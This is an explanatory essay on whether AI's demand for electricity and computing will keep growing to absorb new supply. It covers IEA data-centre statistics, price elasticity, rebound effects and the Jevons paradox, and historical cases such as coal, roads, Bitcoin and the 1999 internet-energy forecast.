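# Is AI's demand for electricity and computing limited by physics, or will it always grow to use new supply?

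## What the question asks

Data centres are buildings that house the servers behind websites, cloud software and artificial intelligence. They used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. That was 17 per cent more than in 2024, and use at data centres that specialise in AI rose by 50 per cent. Total global electricity demand grew by 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

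Data centres still use a small part of the world's electricity. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026) puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7 per cent of it. Their share of the growth was larger. They used about 70 TWh more than the year before, roughly a twelfth of the world's increase. Estimates of data centre consumption vary, and a United Nations University institute put the 2025 figure at 448 TWh, as Moneywise reported.

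People who study this growth disagree about what, if anything, will stop it. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use words such as "demand", "limit" and "used" in several senses.

### Power, energy, compute and tokens

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over a period. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. A year has 8,760 hours, so a data centre that drew one gigawatt all year would use 8.76 TWh. Dividing 485 TWh by 8,760 hours gives an average draw of about 55 GW for all the world's data centres, or roughly the full output of 55 large nuclear reactors. Announcements of new data centres usually give a figure in gigawatts, which readers can easily mistake for average use. The IEA notes that operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first.

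Compute is computing work, whether already done or available to be done. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations or in chip-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Customers mostly buy it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads or writes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects people to buy AI "on a meter", as they buy electricity or water, paying by the token, according to Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026).

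The energy needed for computing varies over time and between tasks. The IEA finds that the energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Running every conventional internet search as a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now. But a request can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query if it involves generating video, "reasoning" (working through long intermediate steps before answering) or agents, which carry out many-step tasks on their own. We therefore can't tell much about electricity use from the number of requests unless we also know what they were for.

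### Demand is a quantity at a price

The question "How much energy will AI want?" has no answer until a price is specified, because economists define demand as a schedule of quantities, one for each price. A law firm might have a model read every contract it signs if that costs a few pence a contract, but only the disputed ones if it costs fifty pounds. Moneywise quoted Altman as saying at an infrastructure summit in March 2026 that if OpenAI cannot build enough compute, it either "can't sell it or the price gets really high". Either way, some customers go without. Latent demand is the purchases they would make at a lower price, or with more capacity, but do not make now.

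How much of that latent demand a price cut releases depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for a one per cent fall in price. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, a paper on cryptocurrency mining whose model covers any useful computing work, write it as

ε = −(P / Q) × (dQ / dP)

where P is the price, Q is the quantity that buyers want at that price, and dQ/dP is the change in quantity per unit change in price. The minus sign makes the result positive, since buyers take more as the price falls. Demand is elastic when ε is above one and inelastic when it is below. At exactly one, a price cut leaves total spending where it was.

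A product's elasticity of demand can change as its price changes. Hull and Sattath give the example of a straight-line demand curve, Q = 1 + 3(1 − P), on which price and quantity both start at 1. The elasticity at that point is 3, a very strong response. At half the price, buyers take 2.5 units and the elasticity is 0.6. At a price of zero, they take 4 units and stop, having reached saturation, the point at which a lower price brings little or no further use. An analyst who measures a strong response to price today therefore cannot infer from it what buyers will do after prices have fallen tenfold.

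The answer also depends on which price is meant. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which examines the use of AI to assess and check work, argues that the relevant cost is the total cost of a usable result, and the fee for running the model is only part of that. If setting up the system and reviewing its output make up four-fifths of the total, halving the price of tokens cuts the total by only a tenth, and even an eager buyer may buy little more. The paper also warns that cheaper AI does not always lead to greater use, since an organisation may have little latent demand or little trust in the evaluator.

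### More supply and better efficiency

"AI will always use more" can mean that demand grows to use new power plants and data centres, or that more efficient chips and software raise total energy use. People often cite evidence for one claim to support the other, but the two hold under different conditions.

When a utility connects a new power station and a data-centre company installs chips to run on it, the supply of computing grows but the energy needed for each task stays the same. The company lowers its price to sell the additional computing. If buyers respond by ordering any more tasks, which means elasticity is above zero, electricity use rises.

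If engineers halve the electricity that a task needs, existing tasks use half as much. But the task also becomes cheaper to provide, so buyers order more of it. *Catching on the Rebound* describes such efficiency changes as "tantamount to changes in the price" of whatever service the energy provides. The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that is lost to this extra demand. *The rebound effect* (Sorrell and Dimitropoulos, 2008) gives a rigorous definition. When the rebound exceeds 100 per cent, the efficiency gain raises total energy use. Economists call this backfire, or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865.

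The threshold is an elasticity of one. Suppose the energy and cost of a task both fall by half, and elasticity stays constant at ε. The number of tasks rises by a factor of 2^ε. Each task takes half the energy, so total energy use changes by a factor of 2^ε ÷ 2, or 2^(ε − 1).

| Elasticity | Tasks (before = 1) | Energy use (before = 1) | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 41% |
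| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 183% |

With an elasticity of 1.5, buyers order 2.83 times as many tasks and energy use rises to 1.41 times its old level. With an elasticity of 0.5, they order 1.41 times as many tasks, but energy use falls to 0.71 times its old level. The threshold is an elasticity of one because, if the cost of a task is proportional to its energy use, total energy use is proportional to total spending, and buyers spend more after a price cut only when elasticity is above one.

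This argument depends heavily on the assumption that cost and energy fall together. Electricity is only part of the cost of computing, so a chip that halved electricity use and changed nothing else would lower the price by less than half. The elasticity above which energy use rises would then be higher than one.

A backfire can also be temporary. If efficiency keeps improving along the straight-line curve above, with energy and cost per task still falling together, energy use rises by a third by the time the cost has fallen to two-thirds of its starting level. Energy use returns to its original level when the cost reaches one-third, and falls to 37 per cent of that level when the cost reaches one-tenth. The buyers and their wants stay the same throughout, but observers would report either a Jevons paradox or a net energy saving depending on whether they watched only the early years or only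 the late ones.

Backfire looks uncommon in the energy services that economists have studied longest. The British research centre CCCEP (2015) gives a best guess of 10 to 30 per cent for the direct rebound in households' car travel and space heating, but cautions that the estimates miss long-term transformations. Steve Sorrell, the energy economist behind those figures, says in the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding Energy Efficiency Rebound* that there is no evidence that efficiency always leads to greater consumption, but that to claim rebound is close to zero is "to fly in the face of ...". AI is much newer than these household services, so it would be rash to apply the same estimates to it.

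The elasticity for AI is hard to estimate because prices are not the only thing that changes. A response to price is a movement along the demand schedule, in which the same buyers, wanting the same things, buy more because the product is cheaper. The schedule itself shifts when, for example, a model becomes able to write working software and companies that had no use for it at any price start to buy it. The IEA attributes AI's energy demand to improving efficiency, surging uptake and changing model capabilities. Efficiency affects buyers mainly by lowering the price, while new capabilities shift demand. Uptake may grow for either reason.

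A hypothetical case based on the IEA's growth rates illustrates how much this matters. Suppose the energy and price of a standard task both fell tenfold in a year in which AI electricity use rose by 50 per cent, so that the number of tasks rose fifteenfold. If the price cut caused all of that rise, the elasticity is about 1.2, and efficiency raised energy use. If instead better models would have doubled the number of tasks even at the old price, the electricity statistics are the same, but the price cut accounts for only a 7.5-fold rise, the elasticity is about 0.9, and efficiency lowered energy use below what it would otherwise have been.

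### When new supply finds buyers

"New supply always gets used" comes close to being true by definition if the price may fall as far as it has to. By the time a data centre opens, its owner has already paid for the building and the chips. Selling computing cheaply then beats leaving the chips idle, provided the price covers the electricity and other running costs. If somebody else pays those too, the price can go to zero, and almost any capacity will find takers. (Not quite any: the buyers on Hull and Sattath's curve stop at four units even when the product is free.)

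Hull and Sattath's main case is computing that finds buyers only because it sells below cost. Bitcoin miners use electricity on calculations whose only purpose is to earn a cryptocurrency reward. Under a proposed alternative, "proof of useful work", miners would earn the reward by doing computations that customers want, such as the matrix multiplications on which AI models run. Competition would lead miners to pass the reward on to customers as a discount. In a worked example, useful computing costs 1 per unit, customers buy one unit at that price, and mining uses another 0.25, for a total electricity use of 1.25. After the change, the price drops to five-sixths of the cost and customers buy 1.5 units. Total electricity use rises by 20 per cent, to 1.5, even though the wasteful mining has ended.

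All of those 1.5 units have willing buyers, but the customers pay a total of 1.25 for computing that cost 1.5 to produce. The mining reward covers the difference. The same arithmetic would apply to AI services that investors subsidise. High use at subsidised prices is good evidence that people like cheap computing, but not that they would pay for the power stations.

The claim can turn out false once buyers have to cover the full cost of supply: the building, the chips, the electricity and a return for investors. Suppose the price already equals that cost, and companies double their capacity while costs and the amount buyers want at each price stay the same. To sell it all, they must cut the price to 63 per cent of cost if the elasticity is 1.5, and to 25 per cent if it is 0.5, so they lose money in both cases. For new capacity to cover its cost, at least one other condition must hold: capacity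 is so short that the price is above cost, the cost of computing is falling, or buyers want more at each price. High elasticity increases how much new capacity a shortage or falling costs can support, but it cannot replace them.

### Limits on supply, on efficiency and on wants

Talk of AI "hitting a limit" can refer to at least three things. One is a limit on supply, meaning how much electricity or computing anyone can provide. Most of the limits now in the news are of this kind and are temporary. The IEA lists tight supplies of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips, along with planning systems that delay grid connections, as limits on how fast data centres can expand in the near term. Waste heat would set a permanent limit on supply. Practically all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, and at some scale of energy use that heat would itself warm the Earth unacceptably,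 whatever the source of the energy.

A limit on efficiency is the minimum energy that a given piece of computing needs. The best known is the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer releases when it erases one bit of information, which is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Such a limit does not cap total energy use and may even increase it. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that as hardware and infrastructure approach their physical limits, energy consumption starts to follow the demand for computing more directly. Without further efficiency gains, twice the computing takes twice the electricity. However, the energy needed for each task would also stop falling, which would remove one reason for buyers to order more computing.

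Saturation is a limit on what buyers want. Power stations and chips could supply more electricity and computing, but buyers have no use for more that is worth the price, or in the extreme case no use for more at all.

These limits concern different things, so a physical limit and unlimited wants can both be true, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) predicts both an "impending thermal bottleneck" and, in the same passage, a Jevons-type rise in demand as AI makes production cheaper. If wants kept growing while the supply of energy stayed fixed, the price would rise until buyers ordered only what was available, and a great deal of latent demand would remain.

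The word "always" needs a time horizon too. If their electricity use kept growing by 17 per cent a year, data centres would need as much in about 26 years as the whole world used in 2025. Demand could grow rapidly for the rest of this decade without ever reaching that level. The IEA's own projections for 2030 imply growth slower than 17 per cent a year: 950 TWh in the report on AI, and roughly 1,000 TWh in the November 2026 outlook covered in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

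Most answers take one of three positions. Many people in the AI industry hold that as computing gets cheaper and better, customers will keep buying whatever capacity anyone can build. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took this view when he told investors in February 2026 that businesses would "continue to expand from here" (Fortune, 2026). Others expect demand to level off or efficiency to overtake it. They can point to an earlier period in which data centres' workload rose by 340 per cent and their energy use by only 20 to 70 per cent. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) presents these figures but expresses doubt that efficiency will keep up. The third position is that physics sets the limit, however much computing people want to buy, either because each computation needs a minimum amount of energy or because the Earth can shed only so much heat.

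## The case that demand will absorb any new supply

In the 1860s many people in Britain worried that cheap coal would run out. Others replied that the coal would last because better engines and furnaces would get more work from each ton. In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons called this reply "wholly a confusion of ideas" and argued that burning coal more efficiently would lead Britain to burn more of it. Today, people who expect AI to use any amount of electricity and computing borrow his argument, often without his qualifications.

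### Jevons on coal

An industry's coal use is the number of works multiplied by the coal burned in each. Jevons reasoned that if ironmasters find a way to smelt with less coal, their profits rise and investors build more furnaces. The extra output lowers the price of iron, and customers buy more. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. He conceded that this might not happen within every industry, but thought that growth in one trade would then raise coal use in others.

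His main example was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run. According to the second edition of Jevons's *The Coal Question* (1866), "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Later engineers made steam power economical. In 1769 an average engine could raise 5.59 million pounds of water one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. James Watt's improved engine of 1776 raised 21.6 million pounds, and the average Cornish engine of 1859 raised 54 million. Jevons put a query beside the last figure, which may refer to 112 pounds of coal, in which case the gain over 1769 was about sevenfold rather than nearly tenfold.

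Those numbers measure only efficiency. For evidence on consumption, Jevons relied on the Scottish iron trade, where coal use per ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds while total coal use rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. Cheaper smelting can't explain all of that growth, and the author Jevons quotes on the trade's growth attributed it only "in some part" to the new process.

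Jevons limited his claim to industry. Households burned about a third of Britain's coal, and he accepted that if families kept smaller fires, most of the coal they saved would remain for later generations. He also saw that each improvement to the engine reduced how much further it could be improved. A good engine of his day burned about 4 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and a theoretically perfect one working between the same temperatures would have needed 1.86.

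Jevons was wrong to think it unreasonable to expect that anything better would replace coal. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. But demand for mechanical power did keep growing, as he predicted, even as people replaced coal with other sources.

### Khazzoom, Brookes and Saunders

Economists returned to the argument after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when governments began to require more efficient cars and appliances. Daniel Khazzoom argued in 1980 that people would use the improved appliances more, which would offset some of the saving. Critics replied that he had ignored the higher purchase price of efficient equipment, which reduces the incentive to use it more.

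Len Brookes, a British economist, made a broader case about whole economies, which *UKERC Review of Evidence for the Rebound Effect* (Sorrell and Dimitropoulos, 2007) traces to several separate arguments. Brookes held that better forms of energy, especially electricity, had made labour and machinery more productive, and that the resulting growth had outrun the savings in energy. Analysts usually calculate those savings by working out how much energy today's output would have needed at past levels of efficiency, then subtracting the energy actually used. Brookes objected that if efficiency helped to cause the growth, the economy would not have reached today's output without it. He also argued that when energy prices jump, efficiency allows an economy to absorb the shock and go on using more energy than it could otherwise have afforded.

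Harry Saunders turned the idea into formal economics and named it the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate. It holds that, at a fixed real price of energy, efficiency gains raise energy use above what it would have been without them. Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and neoclassical growth*, tested it in the standard model of economic growth, where output depends on capital, labour and energy:

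Y = F(K, L, τE)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, E is energy and τ is the useful effect obtained from each unit of energy. An efficiency gain raises τ. Firms then need less energy for their existing work, but each unit of energy also produces more, which gives them a reason to buy extra. Whether they use more or less energy overall depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily energy can replace labour and capital.

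The simplest version of the model uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which σ equals one and energy always earns the same share of national income. If the price of energy is fixed, energy use must then rise in proportion to output. Any technical progress raises output, so any technical progress raises energy use, and backfire is inevitable. Other functions leave the result open. For one common form, Saunders later showed that an efficiency gain lowers energy use in the short run only if

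σ < 1 − s

where s is the share of energy in the value of output. The same function implies a rebound of σ ÷ (1 − s) as long as capital and labour stay fixed. If energy makes up a tenth of the value of output, a σ of 0.5 gives a rebound of 56 per cent, and a σ of one gives 111 per cent.

Richard Howarth objected in 1997 that firms need machines and workers, as well as fuel, to produce heat, light or motion. If energy is half the cost of providing these services, and the services are a tenth of the cost of output, then energy is only a twentieth of the total cost. A gain in energy efficiency barely lowers the price of the final product, so it has little effect on sales. Saunders replied that this result came from Howarth's assumption that energy and equipment combine in fixed proportions. When he let firms substitute one for the other, the model again produced backfire, in which efficiency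 gains increase total energy use.

The theory is weak because a modeller can determine the answer by choosing the equation. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos point out that some of the functions economists commonly use always produce backfire and others never do. The abstract of *The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and neoclassical growth* describes its analysis as "by no means proving the postulate". Sorrell and Dimitropoulos conclude that there is no strong evidence for the general claim.

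They do, however, expect backfire with general-purpose technologies, which have many uses and much room for improvement, especially when the technology is new and used by producers. Their leading examples are steam engines and electric motors, and they put computers in the same class. They think backfire is much less likely with home insulation. AI may well resemble the steam engine in these respects. It also lets firms use electricity and chips for work they would otherwise pay people to do, and a high σ means that this substitution is easy.

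### Estimates for whole economies

Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 33 studies of how much of an energy saving remains once prices, incomes and industries have adjusted. Most of the studies estimated that the rebound, the share of the expected saving that is lost, was 50 per cent or more. The reviewers considered the studies too few and too different in method to combine into a single statistical estimate.

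In 21 of the 33 studies, the researchers used computable general equilibrium models, which simulate an economy where households and industries buy from one another and prices adjust until supply matches demand. They ran the simulation with and without an efficiency gain and compared energy use. In one study of Britain, a 5 per cent gain across all 25 sectors of the model cut energy use by 3.5 per cent in the short run and 2.5 per cent in the long run, for rebounds of 30 and 50 per cent. But the results depend heavily on elasticities that the modeller has to assume.

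Some economists try to avoid assuming elasticities by using historical data. Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern (2021) used American monthly and quarterly data on energy use, energy prices and gross domestic product (GDP) from 1973 to 2016. They looked for falls in energy use that neither prices nor GDP could explain, treated these as gains in efficiency, and tracked energy use afterwards. Within about four years, energy use returned to where it would have been without those gains, a rebound of roughly 100 per cent.

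In December 2025 Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, applied a similar method to data from 1976 to 2024 but allowed the relationships to change over time. Santetti estimated the rebound at 12 turning points of the American economy. These are the median results from the monthly data for the six peaks:

| Time after the efficiency gain | Range of median rebounds |
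|---|---|
| 1 year | 76–87% |
| 2 years | 92–99% |
| 3 years | 97–100% |
| 5 years | 99–100% |

Only the estimates for July 1990 passed 100 per cent, and the highest was 100.2. The quarterly data gave somewhat lower figures, 94 to 99 per cent after three years. If these results are right, efficiency gains save almost no energy after a few years, but they don't increase energy use, contrary to Jevons's claim.

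One objection is that such statistics can't easily separate efficiency from growth. An economy that shifts from steelmaking to banking will use less energy per dollar of output even if its machines don't improve. Recoveries, recessions and the weather also change energy use. Berner and colleagues (2022) responded by adding many more variables, including industrial production, unemployment, exchange rates and producer prices. They still found rebounds of 78 to 101 per cent in the United States, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. Santetti also tried other measures of economic activity and found similar results. Brookes would answer that nobody should try to separate efficiency from growth completely, because efficiency is one of the causes of growth.

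Using more variables helps with hidden causes, but Santetti's method has another problem. It compares the initial fall in energy use with the fall that remains later, and if none remains, it counts the rebound as 100 per cent. Santetti also first removes the long-run trend from energy use. This leaves a series that hovers around its average, and most disturbances to such a series fade by themselves. An unusually mild winter would lower energy use for a few months and then register as a complete rebound. The estimates near 100 per cent are therefore weaker evidence than their narrow ranges suggest, and the figure of 50 per cent or more in the review by Brockway and colleagues seems a safer summary.

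### Why AI might have no saturation point

None of those studies measured AI. The argument that demand for AI is unlimited rests on features of the technology itself, and it has several premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

One premise is that more computing produces better answers. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* contrasts today's reasoning models with earlier systems, whose developers ran short of good training text. A reasoning model can try several approaches, discard the bad ones and check its result, and its accuracy tends to rise as it does more of this. Developers can also train such models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, without needing more human writing. The paper concludes that there is "no natural saturation point" as long as more computing improves performance. It predicts that even if hardware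 became ten times more efficient and software a thousand times, developers and users would use the gains for deeper reasoning and larger deployments.

But more compute can keep improving an answer after the improvement is no longer worth the price. A hypothetical firm loses £500 each time a model gets a certain task wrong. With one unit of compute, the model is right 70 per cent of the time, and each tenfold increase adds ten percentage points. The firm chooses the amount of compute that minimises its compute spending plus its expected losses from errors.

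| Price per unit of compute | Units bought | Success rate | Spending on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 10 | 80% | £10 |
| £0.10 | 100 | 90% | £10 |
| £0.01 | 1,000 | 100% | £10 |
| £0.001 | 1,000 | 100% | £1 |

After each of the first two price cuts, the firm spends the whole saving on better answers, in line with the no-saturation argument. Its spending stays at £10, so if energy per unit falls in proportion to the price, its energy use stays level too. After the third cut it has no errors left to remove, and its energy use falls by nine-tenths. Real tasks are messier, and few models reach 100 per cent on hard ones, but the same reasoning applies. For energy use to rise, the firm must find more tasks, or tasks on which mistakes cost more.

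A second premise is that agents remove the limit of human attention. People can only watch so many films or read so many search results in a day, and *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* gives this as one reason demand for earlier computing services levelled off. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so a chatbot that writes only for that person doesn't need to produce more than that in a day. But an agent that tests software or searches for a new material can produce millions of words of working that nobody reads, and its owner can run a thousand copies at once.

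This argument is convincing for work that a computer can check, such as code that can be tested automatically. It is weaker where a person has to judge the result, because a lawyer would still have to review every draft if a thousand agents wrote legal advice. Somebody also has to decide that the work is worth paying for. With agents, demand is limited by the number of results people can use rather than the hours they spend reading. That limit is probably much higher, but nobody knows by how much.

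The remaining premise is that new capabilities keep opening new uses. Jevons made the same argument about engines. He thought steam ploughs were almost cheaper than horses and that a modest saving in fuel would put them on every farm. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, describe several ways this could happen with AI. Cheaper AI can lead people to use more of the same service. It can also spread into speakers, refrigerators and phones, and people replace some of these early because only the newest models run the new features. If AI proves to be a general-purpose technology, it could change what whole industries produce.

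Luccioni and colleagues' main evidence on direct use is that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even though each generation of chips was more efficient. A strong rebound could explain that growth, but so could AI models becoming more useful, which would lead buyers to want more at any given price. They call an overall increase in resource use "highly plausible" and ask technology companies for better data. They also acknowledge that people made similar predictions about computing during the dot-com boom, and that electricity use then did not rise as forecast.

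### DeepSeek and the companies that sell computing

Investors had to weigh the argument in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable AI model that was much cheaper than its American rivals. Many reasoned that if AI needed less computing, it would need fewer power stations. Energy stocks lost more than $40 billion in value on a single Monday, according to Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate* (2025).

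Others drew the opposite conclusion within days. The economist Nouriel Roubini predicted that cheaper AI would "massively increase demand" for computing, and analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley saw "multiple indications" that the Jevons paradox applied. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" on social media when Chevron and GE Vernova said, the day after the fall, that they were building gas-fired plants beside data centres, with enough output for 3 million homes.

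The investors who sold were wrong about the following year, when electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by half. It is unclear whether cheaper models sped up or slowed this growth, because companies had ordered many of the buildings and chips before DeepSeek's release, and the models also improved during the year. Still, energy use grew rapidly while the cost of a given capability fell sharply, so greater efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce energy use.

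Nadella's view is common among heads of technology companies. In February 2025 Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told investors that he had never seen total spending on a technology fall because it became cheaper. In March Jensen Huang told Nvidia's developer conference that agents and reasoning needed about a hundred times as much computing as the industry had expected a year earlier. Later that year Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted a factory able to produce "a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week", as quoted in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*. That would add 52 GW of capacity a year, close to the average power draw of all the world's data centres in 2025.

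All four men have a financial interest in predicting strong demand. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing, Nvidia sells the chips, and OpenAI needs investors to pay for its data centres before customers do. But they also see orders and usage figures that outsiders don't, and their companies would lose a great deal of money by building too much. Their statements are useful evidence of what the industry plans to build, but deserve more suspicion as forecasts of what customers will pay for.

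### Roads and Bitcoin

Road traffic is the best-known example of demand that grows to fill new capacity. Luccioni and colleagues mention it as a case in which improvements led to more congestion. The standard measurement comes from Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner's study of American cities, *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011). They found that when the total length of a city's interstate lanes increases by 10 per cent, traffic on those highways rises by almost exactly 10 per cent, and congestion returns.

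Planners tend to build roads where they expect traffic, so a simple comparison of cities could confuse cause and effect. Duranton and Turner got around this with old maps, including a 1947 plan for the highways, railway routes from 1898 and the paths of early expeditions. These influenced where the roads went but have little to do with what makes people drive today. The extra traffic came mainly from residents driving more, from lorries and from people moving into the city, and little of it had shifted from other roads.

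AI companies blur cause and effect in the same way when they sign contracts for power from unbuilt plants. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google accounted for almost 30 per cent of corporate power purchase agreements in 2020, according to Luccioni and colleagues. A new wind farm may have a buyer on its first day only because that buyer's contract led the developer to build it.

Roads also differ from data centres in how people pay for them. Most American drivers pay nothing at the point of use, so the main deterrent to using a busy road is the time lost in traffic. A new lane reduces the delay, and people drive more until it is back to about where it was. Because drivers aren't charged for the lane, their heavy use of it doesn't show whether they would pay its full cost, as with subsidised computing. Nor does it show that demand is unlimited, since the same highways are nearly empty at four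 in the morning, when there is no delay.

Bitcoin miners will buy almost any amount of electricity if it is cheap enough. They compete to solve a puzzle, and roughly every ten minutes one of them wins a fixed number of new coins plus some fees. When more machines join, the network makes the puzzle harder so that new coins are issued at the same rate. Miners keep adding machines as long as their share of the reward exceeds their costs.

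Their total spending cannot stay above the value of the reward for long, and this sets a ceiling on the energy they use:

maximum energy use = value of the reward ÷ price of electricity

Suppose bitcoin miners earn $10 billion a year in rewards. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, they can afford at most 200 TWh a year, and less once they have paid for machines. If the price of electricity halves, that limit doubles to 400 TWh, so miners do absorb new supply as it gets cheaper. More efficient machines don't change the limit, because miners run more calculations for the same money, a rebound of 100 per cent. But if the price of bitcoin halves, the limit halves too, regardless of how much electricity is available.

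In AI, the reward for computing is what customers will pay for the results, rather than an amount fixed by a protocol. Optimists are claiming that this amount will keep growing. If data centres used ten times as much electricity as they do now, they would use 4,850 TWh a year, about a sixth of what the world used in 2025. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $340 billion a year. If electricity made up a tenth of the full cost of computing, customers would have to pay about $3.4 trillion a year, or roughly 3 per cent of current world output.

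## The case that demand levels off or efficiency overtakes it

People who expect AI's electricity use to level off often begin with a failed forecast. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that personal computers and the internet would revive the American power industry. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reproduces their article and the emails that followed. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used 290 TWh a year, about 8 per cent of US electricity, and that all computers and chips used about 13 per cent. They thought it reasonable to expect half the grid to be powering the digital economy "within the next decade".

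They reasoned, much as AI companies do today, that chips were becoming more efficient but people were buying more of them and giving them more to do. George W. Bush soon repeated the 8 per cent figure while campaigning in Michigan, as Bryce reported in *Interactive Week*, and investment banks used it in their reports.

### Koomey's recount

Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) went through Mills's underlying report item by item in *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"*. They worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and could check many of his assumptions against measurements.

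| Item | Mills (TWh a year) | Koomey (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 |
| Office computers | 44 | 7.2 |
| Home computers | 31 | 5.0 |
| Routers | 24 | 5.2 |
| Manufacturing the equipment | 29 | 6.0 |
| Total | 295 | 36 |

Mills had assumed that ordinary mainframes drew as much power as a large supercomputer. He had also counted 4 million websites as 4 million servers, although one server can host dozens of sites. He assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, while Koomey's team thought even 200 watts was too high. The team estimated the total at about 1 per cent of US electricity use.

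The memo dealt only with current use, not with the forecast that the share would reach half, but the forecast failed too. Berkeley Lab (2001) estimated that all office and network equipment used 2 per cent of US electricity in 1999, or 3 per cent with telephone switching and manufacturing, compared with Huber and Mills's 13 per cent. In 2024, data centres used 4.7 per cent, according to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). That figure leaves out home and office computers, but they would not bring the total anywhere near half.

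Huber and Mills were right that computing would need more electricity. American data centres nearly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005, from about 29 to 56 TWh. The 1999 forecast was wrong largely because its starting estimate was about eight times too high. Today's forecasters start from much better counts, so that error is a reason to check their assumptions, but not to expect them to be as far off.

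### More computing on the same electricity

In the 2010s some analysts again predicted steep growth by taking an old estimate of data centres' electricity use and scaling it up in line with internet traffic or investment. Masanet and Lei object in *How much energy do data centers really use?* (2020) that this shortcut captures growth in demand but misses most of the gains in efficiency. With Arman Shehabi, Sarah Smith and Koomey, they made a new count of the world's data centres, which *Science* published as *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020).

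They counted from the equipment upwards. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Data center growth in the United States*, describe the method as applied to American data centres. Analysts use sales data to estimate how many servers, storage drives and network connections are running, and in what kind of building. They multiply each number by an average electricity use, then allow for cooling and other overheads:

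total electricity = (servers + storage + network) × PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a building's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses. The lowest possible value is 1, and at a PUE of 2, cooling, lighting and power losses use as much electricity as the computers do.

A server's power draw depends on how busy it is:

server power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

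In 2010 a common type of server drew 216 watts when idle and 365 watts at full load. Two of them, each working at 10 per cent of capacity, drew a total of 462 watts. Virtualisation software lets an operator move both jobs to one machine. That machine then runs at about 25 per cent of capacity, including some overhead, and draws 253 watts, which is 45 per cent less than the two servers used for the same work.

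Masanet's team measured computing in "compute instances", the virtual computers that run on physical machines. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) reports that there were 6.5 times as many instances in 2018 as in 2010. Data traffic rose 11-fold and storage capacity 26-fold, yet electricity use rose only 6 per cent, from 194 to 205 TWh. The energy used per instance fell by about 20 per cent a year.

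Several improvements made this possible. The energy intensity of servers fell by a factor of four, and storage drives needed almost ten times less energy per terabyte. Operators ran five times as many instances on each server, so the number of physical servers rose by only 30 per cent. Average PUE fell by a quarter as work moved to very large data centres with efficient cooling. The lower PUE offset growth in the computing equipment's own electricity use, which must have risen by about 40 per cent if total use rose by 6 per cent.

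Instances vary in how much computing they do, so 6.5 times as many instances could mean more or less than 6.5 times as much work. Mytton, in *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, considers only two research groups' global models credible, Masanet's and one that estimated that data centres used 350 to 500 TWh in 2021. Even the lower figure is 70 per cent above Masanet's for 2018, which suggests that either use jumped suddenly or Masanet's figure was too low.

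The flat period is also weaker evidence against Jevons's argument than it first appears. With the efficiency of 2018, data centres could have done all the work of 2010 on 32 TWh. They used 205 TWh in 2018 because they were doing far more work. If cheaper computing had caused all of that growth, the rebound would have been 107 per cent, slightly above the 100 per cent beyond which efficiency gains increase total energy use. Some of the growth surely had other causes, such as smartphones and video streaming, so the true rebound was lower, but nobody has measured by how much.

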